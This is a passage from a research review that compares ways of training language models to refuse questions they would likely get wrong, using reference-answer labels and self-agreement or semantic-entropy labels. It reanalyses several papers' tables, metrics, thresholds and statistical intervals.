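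They also asked whether training on self-agreement has any advantage over measuring it when the user asks. They sampled ten answers to each test question from the ordinary fine-tuned model and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. R-Tuning-U had the higher AP in all twelve comparisons, for instance 95.4 against 89.4 with the 13B model on in-domain ParaRel questions. They had expected an estimate learned from other questions to be less accurate than one measured on the question itself. They suggest that learning to predict uncertainty changes the model's internal states in a way that also helps it answer easy questions.

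Some of the gap has more mundane causes. A share of ten samples can take at most ten values, so thousands of test questions are tied, whereas R-Tuning-U's confidence comes from probabilities that vary continuously. The tuned model was also right more often, by almost eight points with the 13B model on out-of-domain ParaRel questions, and higher accuracy also raises AP. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model can learn something useful from labels based only on disagreement among its own answers.

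### The semantic entropy experiment

Tjandra and colleagues moved further away from reference answers, since SE-Tuning uses the model's own unchecked answers as training targets. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SQuAD (questions written to test reading of Wikipedia passages, but given here without the passages). They tested each tuned model on all four datasets. They also trained a fifth model on TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions together and tested it on that mixture and on SQuAD, for a total of 18 pairs of training and test data.

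They ran all 18 pairs in two formats, prompting for an answer "as briefly as possible", which produces a name or a number, or for a single complete sentence. For SE-Tuning, they tried DeBERTa and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge meaning. Each score is the accuracy-engagement distance (AED), for which lower is better, averaged over the pairs in its row. "Untuned" is Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any refusal tuning.

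| Answers and test questions | SE-Tuning (Llama-70B) | SE-Tuning (DeBERTa) | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Untuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences, in-domain | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short, in-domain | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Sentences, out-of-domain | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short, out-of-domain | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

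With the large judge, SE-Tuning has a better average AED than R-Tuning in all four rows. It is ahead in 33 of the 36 separate comparisons and never far behind, though a few of its leads are no larger than the variation between training runs.

Refusal tuning as a whole looks weaker when compared with the untuned model. In three of the four rows, R-Tuning's average is worse than the untuned model's. R-Tuning worsened the AED in 18 of the 36 individual comparisons, and SE-Tuning with the large judge worsened it in five. Four of those five were on TriviaQA, where there is little to gain from refusing because the untuned model is right on about four in five sentence answers and three in four short ones.

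### The headline gains

Tjandra and colleagues summarize the results as AED reductions of up to 30.1% for sentences and 8.7% for short answers in-domain, and up to 25.0% and 6.9% out-of-domain. Each figure compares SE-Tuning with whichever earlier method did worse in that row. For sentences that was R-Tuning-U, and for short answers it was R-Tuning. The reductions against each alternative are:

| Answers and test questions | Against R-Tuning | Against R-Tuning-U | Against the untuned model |
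| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences, in-domain | 8.8% | 30.1% | 4.2% |
| Short, in-domain | 8.7% | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Sentences, out-of-domain | 7.3% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Short, out-of-domain | 6.9% | 2.5% | 9.9% |

The 30.1% improvement (from 0.521 to 0.364) is therefore measured against another reference-free label. In the same row, the improvement is about 9% over gold-answer labels (from 0.399 to 0.364) and about 4% over doing nothing.

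R-Tuning-U also had almost no chance of working on sentences, because it compares answer strings and a model rarely writes the same full sentence twice. If all ten strings differ, even the highest threshold marks the question "abstain". Its AED on BioASQ fits this explanation, ranging from 0.56 to 0.66, close to the 0.71 scored by a model that refuses everything. On short answers, where strings often match, R-Tuning-U comes within 0.012 of SE-Tuning. The large gain on sentences is good evidence for grouping answers by meaning, but it is little evidence about whether reference answers are necessary.

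A 30.1% reduction in AED also does not mean a 30.1% reduction in hallucination, and the averages do not show which model hallucinates less. Suppose one model answers every question and gets 36.4% of them wrong. Its AED is 0.364, which is SE-Tuning's score for in-domain sentences. Suppose another gets 45% of the questions right and 12.6% wrong, and refuses the rest. Its AED is 0.399, which is R-Tuning's score, also for in-domain sentences, but only 22% of its answers are wrong. Both models are invented, and the real ones may be quite different, but the AED alone cannot rule out that R-Tuning hallucinates less.

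### Nine thresholds against one setting

Tjandra and colleagues used a labeled validation set to choose among nine thresholds for each of SE-Tuning and R-Tuning-U. R-Tuning has no threshold, and they did not vary its labeling rule, so they tried only one version of it.

This matters because the threshold controls how many training questions end in a refusal, and the AED penalizes refusals heavily. The next table averages the detailed results for each training set over tests on all four datasets. The "wrong before tuning" columns give the untuned model's AED on questions from the training dataset. If the model answers every question, this AED equals its error rate, so it also estimates the share of questions that R-Tuning marked "abstain".

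| Training set | Wrong before tuning, sentences | R-Tuning | SE-Tuning (Llama-70B) | Wrong before tuning, short | R-Tuning | SE-Tuning (Llama-70B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 0.366 | 0.368 | 25% | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| BioASQ | 35% | 0.389 | 0.380 | 41% | 0.457 | 0.443 |
| Natural Questions | 43% | 0.428 | 0.373 | 56% | 0.497 | 0.441 |
| SQuAD | 59% | 0.452 | 0.380 | 71% | 0.503 | 0.433 |

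SE-Tuning's average barely depends on the training set, while R-Tuning's gets worse as the training questions get harder. On sentence-length answers, the two methods are level after training on TriviaQA, where R-Tuning labels about a fifth of the questions "abstain", and differ by 0.07 after training on SQuAD, where it labels well over half that way. The pattern is the same on short answers except for TriviaQA, where R-Tuning's in-domain score varied widely between runs (0.315, with a standard deviation of 0.059).

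One would expect this if much of R-Tuning's disadvantage came from having too many refusals in its training data and no way to reduce them. The short-answer results fit this explanation too. R-Tuning-U also beats R-Tuning in 16 of 18 of those comparisons and ties in one, although its entropy measure ignores meaning. On short answers, every method with nine thresholds did better on average than the one method with a single setting. But self-agreement may also give better labels on hard datasets. Four training sets are too few to distinguish the two explanations, but an experiment with an adjustable gold-answer rule could.

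Tjandra and colleagues also report in-domain scores on the same validation questions they used to choose the threshold. They retrained at that threshold with three random seeds, which reduces chance variation from training but not from the choice of questions. Reusing the questions probably explains little of SE-Tuning's advantage over R-Tuning, because the advantage is nearly as large on the out-of-domain scores, which do not have this problem.

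Tjandra and colleagues partly answered the objection about thresholds by plotting right answers against wrong answers for models at all nine thresholds, averaged over out-of-domain tests. For sentences, SE-Tuning with the large judge formed a frontier, meaning that no other method gave more right answers for a given number of wrong ones. This is the paper's strongest evidence for semantic entropy, since it does not depend on choosing a good threshold. But a very cautious model, with ten right answers out of 2,500 and no wrong ones, can lie on the frontier and still have an AED of 0.70, so the paper's inference that SE-Tuning has the lower AED at any threshold does not follow.

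On short answers, there was no frontier, and no method did best across thresholds. The researchers suggest that short answers vary less in wording, so cruder measures of agreement work about as well. The plots also use only one training run per threshold, and the researchers say they would like to repeat the runs.

### The judge that groups the answers

SE-Tuning's lead on sentence answers also depends on which model groups the answers. With DeBERTa, its in-domain AED for sentences is 0.411, worse than R-Tuning (0.399) and the untuned model (0.380). On BioASQ alone, SE-Tuning scores 0.438 with DeBERTa and 0.353 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, while R-Tuning scores 0.377. On short answers, the choice of grouping model hardly matters in-domain and makes a difference of only 0.009 out-of-domain.

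The version that worked on sentences needs no reference answers for its labels, but a model almost nine times the size of the one being trained has to group the answers. Grouping the answers to 2,000 questions takes at most 180,000 judgments, which is still likely to be cheaper than paying biomedical experts to write reference answers. A developer tuning the largest available model has no larger one to do the grouping, and the experiment does not cover that case.

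The judges for the two kinds of label were also unequal. Tjandra and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were tuning, to decide whether an answer matched the reference. If it also set R-Tuning's labels, as seems likely, those labels came from a much weaker judge than the best reference-free labels did. Some of R-Tuning's deficit on sentence-length answers may then reflect poor matching rather than a problem with reference answers.

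### Why self-agreement might be easier to learn

Tjandra and colleagues attribute their result to semantic entropy being a clearer signal for reducing hallucinations than whether the model got a question right. Ten samples grouped by meaning give more information about how sure the model was than one right or wrong answer does, and the researchers think this makes the labels easier to learn and to generalize from.

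Kossen and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, found support for the idea. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it answers. Some probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high, and others predicted whether the answer was correct. They then tested how well each kind detected wrong answers. On the tasks used in training, the two kinds were about equal. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favor of the correctness probes to 2.8 points in favor of the entropy probes. On new tasks, the entropy probes did better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

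They offer two explanations. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's activations are likely to contain it, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts and on reference answers that may contain errors. Consistent with this, their probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than other probes predicted correctness. The second is that a correctness probe may learn a shortcut that works only on its training data, such as recognizing a subject on which the model usually does well.

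This may not carry over to refusal tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's answers as well as its refusals, while a probe doesn't change the model. If the same mechanism applied, the advantage of semantic entropy should also grow on unfamiliar datasets. In the results of Tjandra and colleagues, it shrinks slightly, from 8.8% to 7.3% on sentences and from 8.7% to 6.9% on short answers. R-Tuning-U's lead on ParaRel did grow out-of-domain, but in-domain scores were already near 94, which left little room for a lead there. On MMLU, its lead with the 7B model became a small deficit out-of-domain. A label can also be easy to learn but wrong, as with self-consistent errors.

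Tjandra and colleagues note that the untuned model sometimes has the best AED, and they suspect that their training was too light. They had only 2,000 questions per dataset, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The tuned models could not fit even their training data exactly. This limited capacity to learn gives easily learned labels an advantage that they might lose under full fine-tuning, so it could affect the ranking of the methods as well as their absolute scores. They also used only one base model and recommend trying others. An and Xu later reran all three methods on ParaRel with that base model and one other. The gold-answer labels scored highest in-domain, but on F1 scores that favor them.

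## Is there still a difference when both models answer equally often?

In the early experiments, one kind of label may have looked better only because its model answered more or fewer questions. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Ali Asaria, Tony Salomone and Deep Gandhi adjusted the models trained on self-agreement labels to answer about as often as those trained on labels from reference answers. They detected no difference in hallucination rate on any of six models. This is the most direct test of the two kinds of label so far, but it is small and could have missed differences that would matter in use.

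The six models, three from the Llama family and three from Qwen3, have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used 700 training questions and 700 test questions. Each set has 300 questions from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. No person, place or work appears in both the training set and the test set.

Each model first answered every training question once. The gold-answer version marked a question "abstain" if the model's answer matched neither the reference answer nor any of its listed alternatives. The reference-free version marked the questions on which the model had the least confidence. Both versions then trained the model to respond "I'm not sure" to the marked questions and to repeat its own answers to the rest. The gold-answer version therefore trained the model to repeat only answers that matched a reference, while the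 reference-free version also trained it to repeat any wrong answer it had given confidently.

A separate Gemma model judged the test answers. The table gives the percentage of answered questions that it judged wrong.

| Model | Untuned | Gold-answer labels | Reference-free labels | Coverage, reference-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28% |
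| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19% |

Labels from self-agreement give the lower rate on five models and labels from reference answers on one, but the two rates never differ by more than 4 points.

Asaria and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from extra practice on hard questions. They trained a control version that kept answering the low-confidence questions, with more weight on them in training. It answered nearly everything and hallucinated as much as the untuned model. They conclude that the gain comes from calibration and not from memorization. The control is weak evidence for this because they ran it on only 250 questions, scored by string matching, and the test covers none of the people or places in the training set, so memorizing training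 facts could hardly have helped. It does suggest that extra weight on low-confidence questions doesn't help without the refusals. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers with no refusals also had little effect. On the full test, the change in hallucination rate ranged from a 4.1-point drop to a 3.3-point rise.

### Confidence in one answer

The reference-free labels in this experiment do not come from self-agreement. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the confidence is

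$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

which is the average log-probability per token, computed before any tuning. Taking the average keeps a long answer from looking doubtful just because it has more tokens. Labeling 700 questions this way takes 700 answers, against 7,700 for SE-Tuning. On the six models, the AUROC of this signal was between 0.73 and 0.86.

The result applies to self-agreement labels only if the two signals identify mostly the same questions, which they probably do for short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) compared agreement among ten samples with a signal from a single answer, based on how strongly the model favors one option for the answer's first token. On PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the single-answer signal had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning.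 The correlation between the two averaged 0.67. Gabriel and Wang did not test the average over all tokens that Asaria and colleagues used.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token probability can in principle catch a self-consistent error, if the model gives its repeated answer a low probability. This should be rare with answers of a word or two, because an answer that comes up in all ten samples is usually a very probable one. Even an answer with a probability of 0.74 has only a 5% chance of coming up every time.

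Token probability can also fail where agreement works. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with almost total confidence, although five samples produced four different letters. Sampling from those same probabilities should have produced "D" nearly every time, so the two measurements may have used different settings. The 1B Llama model had an AUROC of 0.78, so not all small models have this problem.

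The gap between the signals is much larger when a model reasons before answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues withheld the least confident answers of three such models on three datasets. At the same coverage, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when they ranked answers by average log-probability, and 85% were wrong when they used semantic entropy. This is probably because the model has already reached an answer in its reasoning by the time it writes the final one, so it gives the final tokens high probability even if the reasoning was bad. Asaria and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off, so their result may not hold with it on.

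### What "no detected difference" can rule out

The test has 700 questions, but the hallucination rate is measured only on those the model answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 266 (38% coverage), and Qwen3-1.7B answered about 56 (8% coverage). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ answers as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 4 percentage points for the Llama model and 12 for the Qwen model.

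The difference between two methods' hallucination rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both rates contain chance error. The estimates below assume that the gold-trained model answered as many questions as the reference-free model and that their errors are independent. A positive difference means that the reference-free model hallucinated more.

| Model | Answers judged | 95% interval, reference-free rate | Difference in points | 95% interval, difference |
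| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 133 | ±8 | −1.5 | −13 to +10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 196 | ±5 | −4.0 | −12 to +4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 266 | ±4 | +1.5 | −5 to +8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56 | ±12 | −3.0 | −20 to +14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63 | ±10 | −3.3 | −17 to +11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 133 | ±7 | −2.9 | −12 to +7 |

Every interval for the difference includes zero, which agrees with the paper's conclusion. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the data are also compatible with the reference-free model having an error rate 8 points above the gold-trained model's 14.9%, which would mean about 50% more errors. For Qwen3-1.7B, the reference-free model's error rate could be 14 points higher.

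Asaria and colleagues relied on the overlap between the two methods' separate intervals. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval because models tend to get the same questions wrong. That would help here on the questions both models answered. However, the interval for Qwen3-1.7B is probably too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the standard formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which Asaria and colleagues computed by repeatedly redrawing the test questions at random, had a similar fault.

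Averaged over the six models, the reference-free rate is 2.2 points lower, with a 95% interval of about 5 points either way if the six results are independent. The results aren't independent, because all six models were tested on the same 700 questions, so the real interval is probably wider. Gold-answer labels could plausibly have an average advantage of a few points, but an advantage of ten points looks implausible.

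None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each version once. That variation can be large, as it was for R-Tuning on TriviaQA in Tjandra and colleagues' experiment.

Showing that two methods perform equally well takes a different test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend choosing a margin too small to matter, then checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. For Llama-3.1-8B, that interval runs from about −4 to +7 points, so the methods count as equivalent only if the margin is larger than about 7 points. If the true rates are equal, an experimenter would need about 2,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 3 points. At 38% coverage, that means about 6,600 test questions. Asaria and colleagues did not run an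 equivalence test, and they describe their result as a failure to detect a difference.

### How closely the coverage matched

The paper gives the gold-trained models' coverage only as a range, about 15% to 50%, while the reference-free models answered 8% to 38%. The gold-trained Qwen3-1.7B must therefore have answered at least about 105 questions, nearly twice as many as its reference-free counterpart, which got about 16 of its 56 answers wrong. If the reference-free model had answered 49 more questions to reach 105, more than 17 errors among them would have raised its error rate above the gold-trained model's. That many errors seems likely, since the untuned model gets three quarters of all questions wrong, and would erase the reference-free model's 3-point lead.

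At the top of the range, one gold-trained model answered about half the questions, at least 12 points more than the reference-free version of the same model. Asaria and colleagues call the remaining gaps small and acknowledge that they favor the reference-free method, if either. Their small size is a good reason not to treat that method's lead on five of the six models as meaningful.

### The price in coverage

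Both methods achieve their low hallucination rates by leaving at least half of the questions unanswered, and usually far more. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B gives about 388 right answers and 312 wrong ones. The reference-free version gives 222 right and 44 wrong, which is 268 fewer wrong answers but also 166 fewer right ones. Qwen3-4B's right answers fall from about 238 to 51. The models probably refuse most often on obscure subjects, where errors are concentrated. Asaria and colleagues found that the 8B Llama model hallucinated on 89% of questions in the least popular quarter and 32% in the most popular.

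The models trained on reference-answer labels may refuse so often partly because the labels come from string matching, which marks any right answer phrased in an unexpected way as "abstain". The researchers suggest using a judge model for the labels as a stronger baseline.

Two other figures in the paper do not fit these coverage levels. The first is a ratio of about seven abstentions on questions the untuned model got wrong for each abstention on one it got right. At 38% coverage, the reference-free Llama-3.1-8B refuses 434 questions, but the untuned model got only about 312 wrong. Even if the tuned model refused all 312, its other 122 or so refusals would be on questions the untuned model got right, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

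The other figure is that 39% of all questions are answered wrongly, and 36% of all questions get wrong answers that are too confident for the signal to flag. At matched coverage, Llama-3.1-8B answers only about 6% of all questions wrongly (38% of the 16.4% it answers), and none of the six models exceeds about 7%. The 36% must come from a setting where the models answer far more questions, but the paper doesn't name it. One possibility is a looser threshold that refuses about a quarter of the questions. The six untuned models are wrong on 62% of questions on average. If there were seven useful abstentions for each wasted one, the models would have to refuse about 27% of questions to bring that down to 39%, and more than half of their remaining answers would still be wrong.

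The number of these confident errors depends on the threshold, although the paper treats them as the limit on what the method can achieve. If a model refuses whatever the signal flags, nearly all of its remaining errors will be unflagged at any threshold. A stricter threshold reduces these errors, but it also makes the model refuse more questions it would have answered correctly.

### A larger test

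Zhang, Wang and colleagues also compared methods at matched coverage, with thousands of test questions per dataset (3,610 from Natural Questions, 9,011 from PopQA and 11,313 from TriviaQA). They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with R-Tuning, and the tuned models answered between 15% and 74% of the questions. They then withheld each untuned model's answers with the highest semantic entropy until it answered as often as its R-Tuning version. R-Tuning had an average hallucination rate of 29.0%, against 23.6% for the untuned models, and its rate was higher in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

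R-Tuning trains on reference answers that contain no reasoning, while the untuned models reasoned before answering. Its answers may have been poorer for that reason, so this result does not show that its labels were worse.

Another comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because the answers come from the same untuned models. They replaced semantic entropy with a probe trained on whether each model's answers were correct, which requires reference answers. At R-Tuning's coverage, the probe left an average hallucination rate of 24.8%, slightly worse than semantic entropy's 23.6%. At the four other sets of coverage levels they tried, semantic entropy's average rate was 0.1 to 1.5 points lower than the probe's. Reference answers therefore gave no advantage in choosing which of an untuned model's answers to withhold. But semantic entropy needs ten extra samples for every question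 a user asks, and they did not train any model to refuse based on it.

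## Which labels work better on subjects not seen in training?

Asaria and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two datasets, so their matched-coverage comparison doesn't show how well either label works on unfamiliar subjects. An and Xu trained models on both kinds of label and tested them on three other datasets. Labels from reference answers did slightly better than self-agreement labels based on semantic entropy, but with either kind the models refused so many questions they could have answered that the choice of label looks minor. Self-agreement labels have a clearer advantage in experiments that predict errors from a model's internal activations, but those experiments don't teach a model to refuse.

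### Trained on ParaRel, tested elsewhere

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ParaRel questions, using R-Tuning, R-Tuning-U and SE-Tuning separately. They tested the tuned models on other ParaRel questions and on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The table gives the combined score $F1_{rel}$, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three training runs. "Prompt only" is the untuned model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, plus six worked examples, three of which end in a refusal. The tuned models received the same prompt.

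| Model and test questions | R-Tuning (gold-answer labels) | SE-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, ParaRel (in-domain) | 79.0 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 49.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 44.5 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 43.5 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama, SciQ | 39.5 | 31.0 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen, ParaRel (in-domain) | 82.7 | 76.5 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54.4 | 45.4 | 51.0 | 56.6 |
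| Qwen, Natural Questions | 38.7 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 48.3 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 24.5 |

In-domain, gold-answer labels score higher than SE-Tuning, by 2.4 points on Llama and 6.2 on Qwen. Some lead is expected because $F1_{rel}$ favors gold-answer labels in-domain.

On subjects not seen in training, R-Tuning, which uses labels from reference answers, scores higher than SE-Tuning in four of six comparisons. These include all three on Llama but only one of three on Qwen, so the advantage may depend on the model. The averages over the six are close, at 45.7 for R-Tuning and 44.2 for SE-Tuning. R-Tuning-U has the highest average, 47.9, although it compares answers as strings and ignores their meaning. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which a better measure of uncertainty gives better transfer, but string matching works reasonably well on answers this short. An and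 Xu don't report the spread between runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

The prompt alone averages 46.1 on the same six tests. Fine-tuning on thousands of labeled questions therefore gained almost nothing on unfamiliar subjects over six examples in a prompt, whichever label it used. (The prompt's results are erratic, though, ranging from 24.5 to 56.6.)

### Refusing what the model knows

The share of all questions that each model answers correctly shows what went wrong:

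| Model and test questions | Untuned | Prompt only | R-Tuning | SE-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, ParaRel (in-domain) | 48.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 45.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 68.4% | 55.3% | 26.3% | 24.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 37.1% | 18.1% | 10.8% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Llama, SciQ | 65.3% | 56.4% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen, ParaRel (in-domain) | 44.1% | 27.4% | 31.8% | 28.0% | 21.3% |
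| Qwen, TriviaQA | 51.7% | 44.9% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 27.6% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen, SciQ | 68.8% | 60.5% | 19.9% | 34.5% | 20.4% |

On TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy falls from 68.4% to 26.3% with gold-answer labels (R-Tuning) and to 24.0% with semantic entropy labels (SE-Tuning). Over the six out-of-domain tests, accuracy falls by an average of 38 points with R-Tuning and 37 with SE-Tuning, while the average gap between the two methods is 5 points. The gap is large only on SciQ with Qwen, where SE-Tuning does better by 14.6 points but the model still loses half of its correct answers.

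Most of the lost answers became refusals. Based on the accuracy figures and the two component F1 scores, after R-Tuning Llama refused at least 51% of the TriviaQA questions it had previously answered correctly, and after SE-Tuning it refused at least 55%. The prompt explains a minor part of this, since it alone lowers Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA by 13 points.

Refusals on this scale would be easier to defend if they fell mainly on questions the model gets wrong. The score for abstaining, $F1_{abs}$, suggests they were not well aimed. If the untuned model gets a share $U$ of the questions wrong, a model that refuses everything scores

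$$F1_{abs} = \frac{2U}{1+U}$$

For Llama on SciQ, $U$ is 0.347, so refusing every question would score 51.5. R-Tuning scored 51.4 and SE-Tuning 50.4. On ParaRel, refusing every question would score 67.7, and the two methods scored 79.6 and 75.0. Across the six out-of-domain tests, neither method beat blanket refusal by more than 6.3 points, and on two of them both scored below it. A model can score below blanket refusal even if its refusals aren't random, because a model that answers some questions will get some wrong. But the models had clearly learned more about when to refuse ParaRel questions than about when to refuse questions in general.

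### The conflict with the earlier result

These results disagree with those of Tjandra and colleagues, whose semantic entropy labels did better on average out-of-domain, for both short and sentence-length answers. Both experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model, but they differ in their metric, grouping model, thresholds and training questions.

The choice of metric cannot explain the out-of-domain disagreement. When a model refuses most questions, its accuracy-engagement distance (AED) depends almost entirely on how many it gets right, and gold-answer labels give more right answers in the same four of six comparisons. An and Xu's figures also put bounds on each model's AED, where lower is better. On AED, gold-answer labels do better in three of the six comparisons and semantic entropy in two, while Llama on Natural Questions is too close to call. The metric does matter in-domain.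 On ParaRel with Llama, SE-Tuning answers more questions than R-Tuning and has a worse F1 score but a better AED (at most 0.415, compared with at least 0.421).

The grouping model is also an unlikely cause. An and Xu used DeBERTa, the weaker of Tjandra and colleagues' two judges. But they asked for short answers, and DeBERTa's labels had also beaten gold-answer labels on short answers in the earlier experiment.

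The threshold is a better candidate. Tjandra and colleagues chose the best of nine thresholds, whereas An and Xu describe no such search for SE-Tuning and do not give the value they used. They say they removed questions with a semantic entropy below 1 before training. The reason they give concerns a reinforcement-learning method, but they trained a version of that method on the same processed data as SE-Tuning, so the filter probably applied to both. If so, it removed every question on which seven or more of the ten samples agreed, since the entropy for such a question cannot exceed 0.94. SE-Tuning would then have had no examples of confident answers to learn from, though the removal of self-consistent errors should have helped it. Even if the filter applied, it did not make Llama refuse easy questions everywhere, since SE-Tuning kept 45.9% accuracy on ParaRel, close to the untuned model's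 48.8%.

The training questions probably matter most. ParaRel covers a limited set of relations in fixed wording, and a model may learn to answer "I don't know" to questions unlike these. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for R-Tuning on the same Llama model with TriviaQA as the training set. The model scored 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ, compared with 43.5 and 39.5 after training on ParaRel. Those gains of 15 and 24 points are much larger than the gaps of 3.5 and 8.5 points between R-Tuning and SE-Tuning on the same two tests. The later experiment also used a model instead of string matching to judge correctness and made three passes over the data instead of one, so the training set may not explain the whole gain. Still, the results show that R-Tuning's performance on new subjects can change a lot even when the kind of label stays the same.

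Part of the benefit may come from the share of training questions marked "abstain". Llama gets about two thirds of the TriviaQA training questions right, so R-Tuning marks about a third "abstain", compared with roughly half on ParaRel. An and colleagues varied this share while holding the training set at 20,000 questions. When they marked more questions "answer", the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strongest on TriviaQA and SciQ, the datasets on which An and Xu's Llama models lost the most.

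*Purging the Gray Zone* uses a broader training set but includes no model trained on semantic entropy. That leaves only two experiments with both kinds of label, and they differ in too many ways to say which difference reversed the result.

### Probes trained on each label

The labels can be compared more cleanly without changing the language model. Kossen and colleagues did this with linear probes, which predict semantic entropy or correctness from a weighted sum of the model's hidden states (its internal activations). The two kinds of probe had equal numbers of training examples, 2,000 for short answers and 1,000 for sentences. Refusals, answer targets and coverage don't affect this comparison, so the label is almost the only difference between the probes.

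To measure transfer, the researchers trained each probe on one of four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions), tested it on the others, and averaged the results. (One figure caption instead describes training on every dataset except the one used for testing, but the detailed procedure in the appendix uses one training dataset at a time.) The table shows by how many AUROC points the entropy probes beat the correctness probes at detecting wrong answers, with standard errors. Negative numbers mean the correctness probes did better.

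| Model and answer length | Same dataset | Other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | +9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | +7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, sentences | −1.9 ± 7.5 | +2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, sentences | −2.0 ± 2.1 | +6.2 ± 1.9 |

The average difference between the entropy probe and the correctness probe is 0.3 points within a dataset and 7.4 points across datasets. The entropy probe is trained without reference answers, so matching the correctness probe at detecting wrong answers on the dataset they were both trained on is already a good result.

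The size of this gap may depend partly on how the probes were trained and tested. Kossen and colleagues chose layers separately for each kind of probe, based on performance within a dataset, and those layers may not be the ones that transfer best. For Llama-3-70B, they used the last five layers for the entropy probes and layers 31 to 35, less than halfway up, for the correctness probes. They also dropped questions with middling entropy when training the entropy probes on Llama-2-70B's sentences, but not when training the correctness probes, where this filter didn't help. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was especially large on BioASQ, which has many yes-no questions, so this one unusual dataset may account for part of the average gap.

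Later papers also found that correctness probes often transfer badly, though some transfer better than others. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found large drops between datasets for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. *U-Space* (2026) reports that several kinds of supervised probe did well on the benchmark used to fit them but often failed on others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on a Llama model beat the majority guess by 18.9 points within a dataset and by 15.2 on other datasets. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the majority guess, on average, when moved to another dataset.

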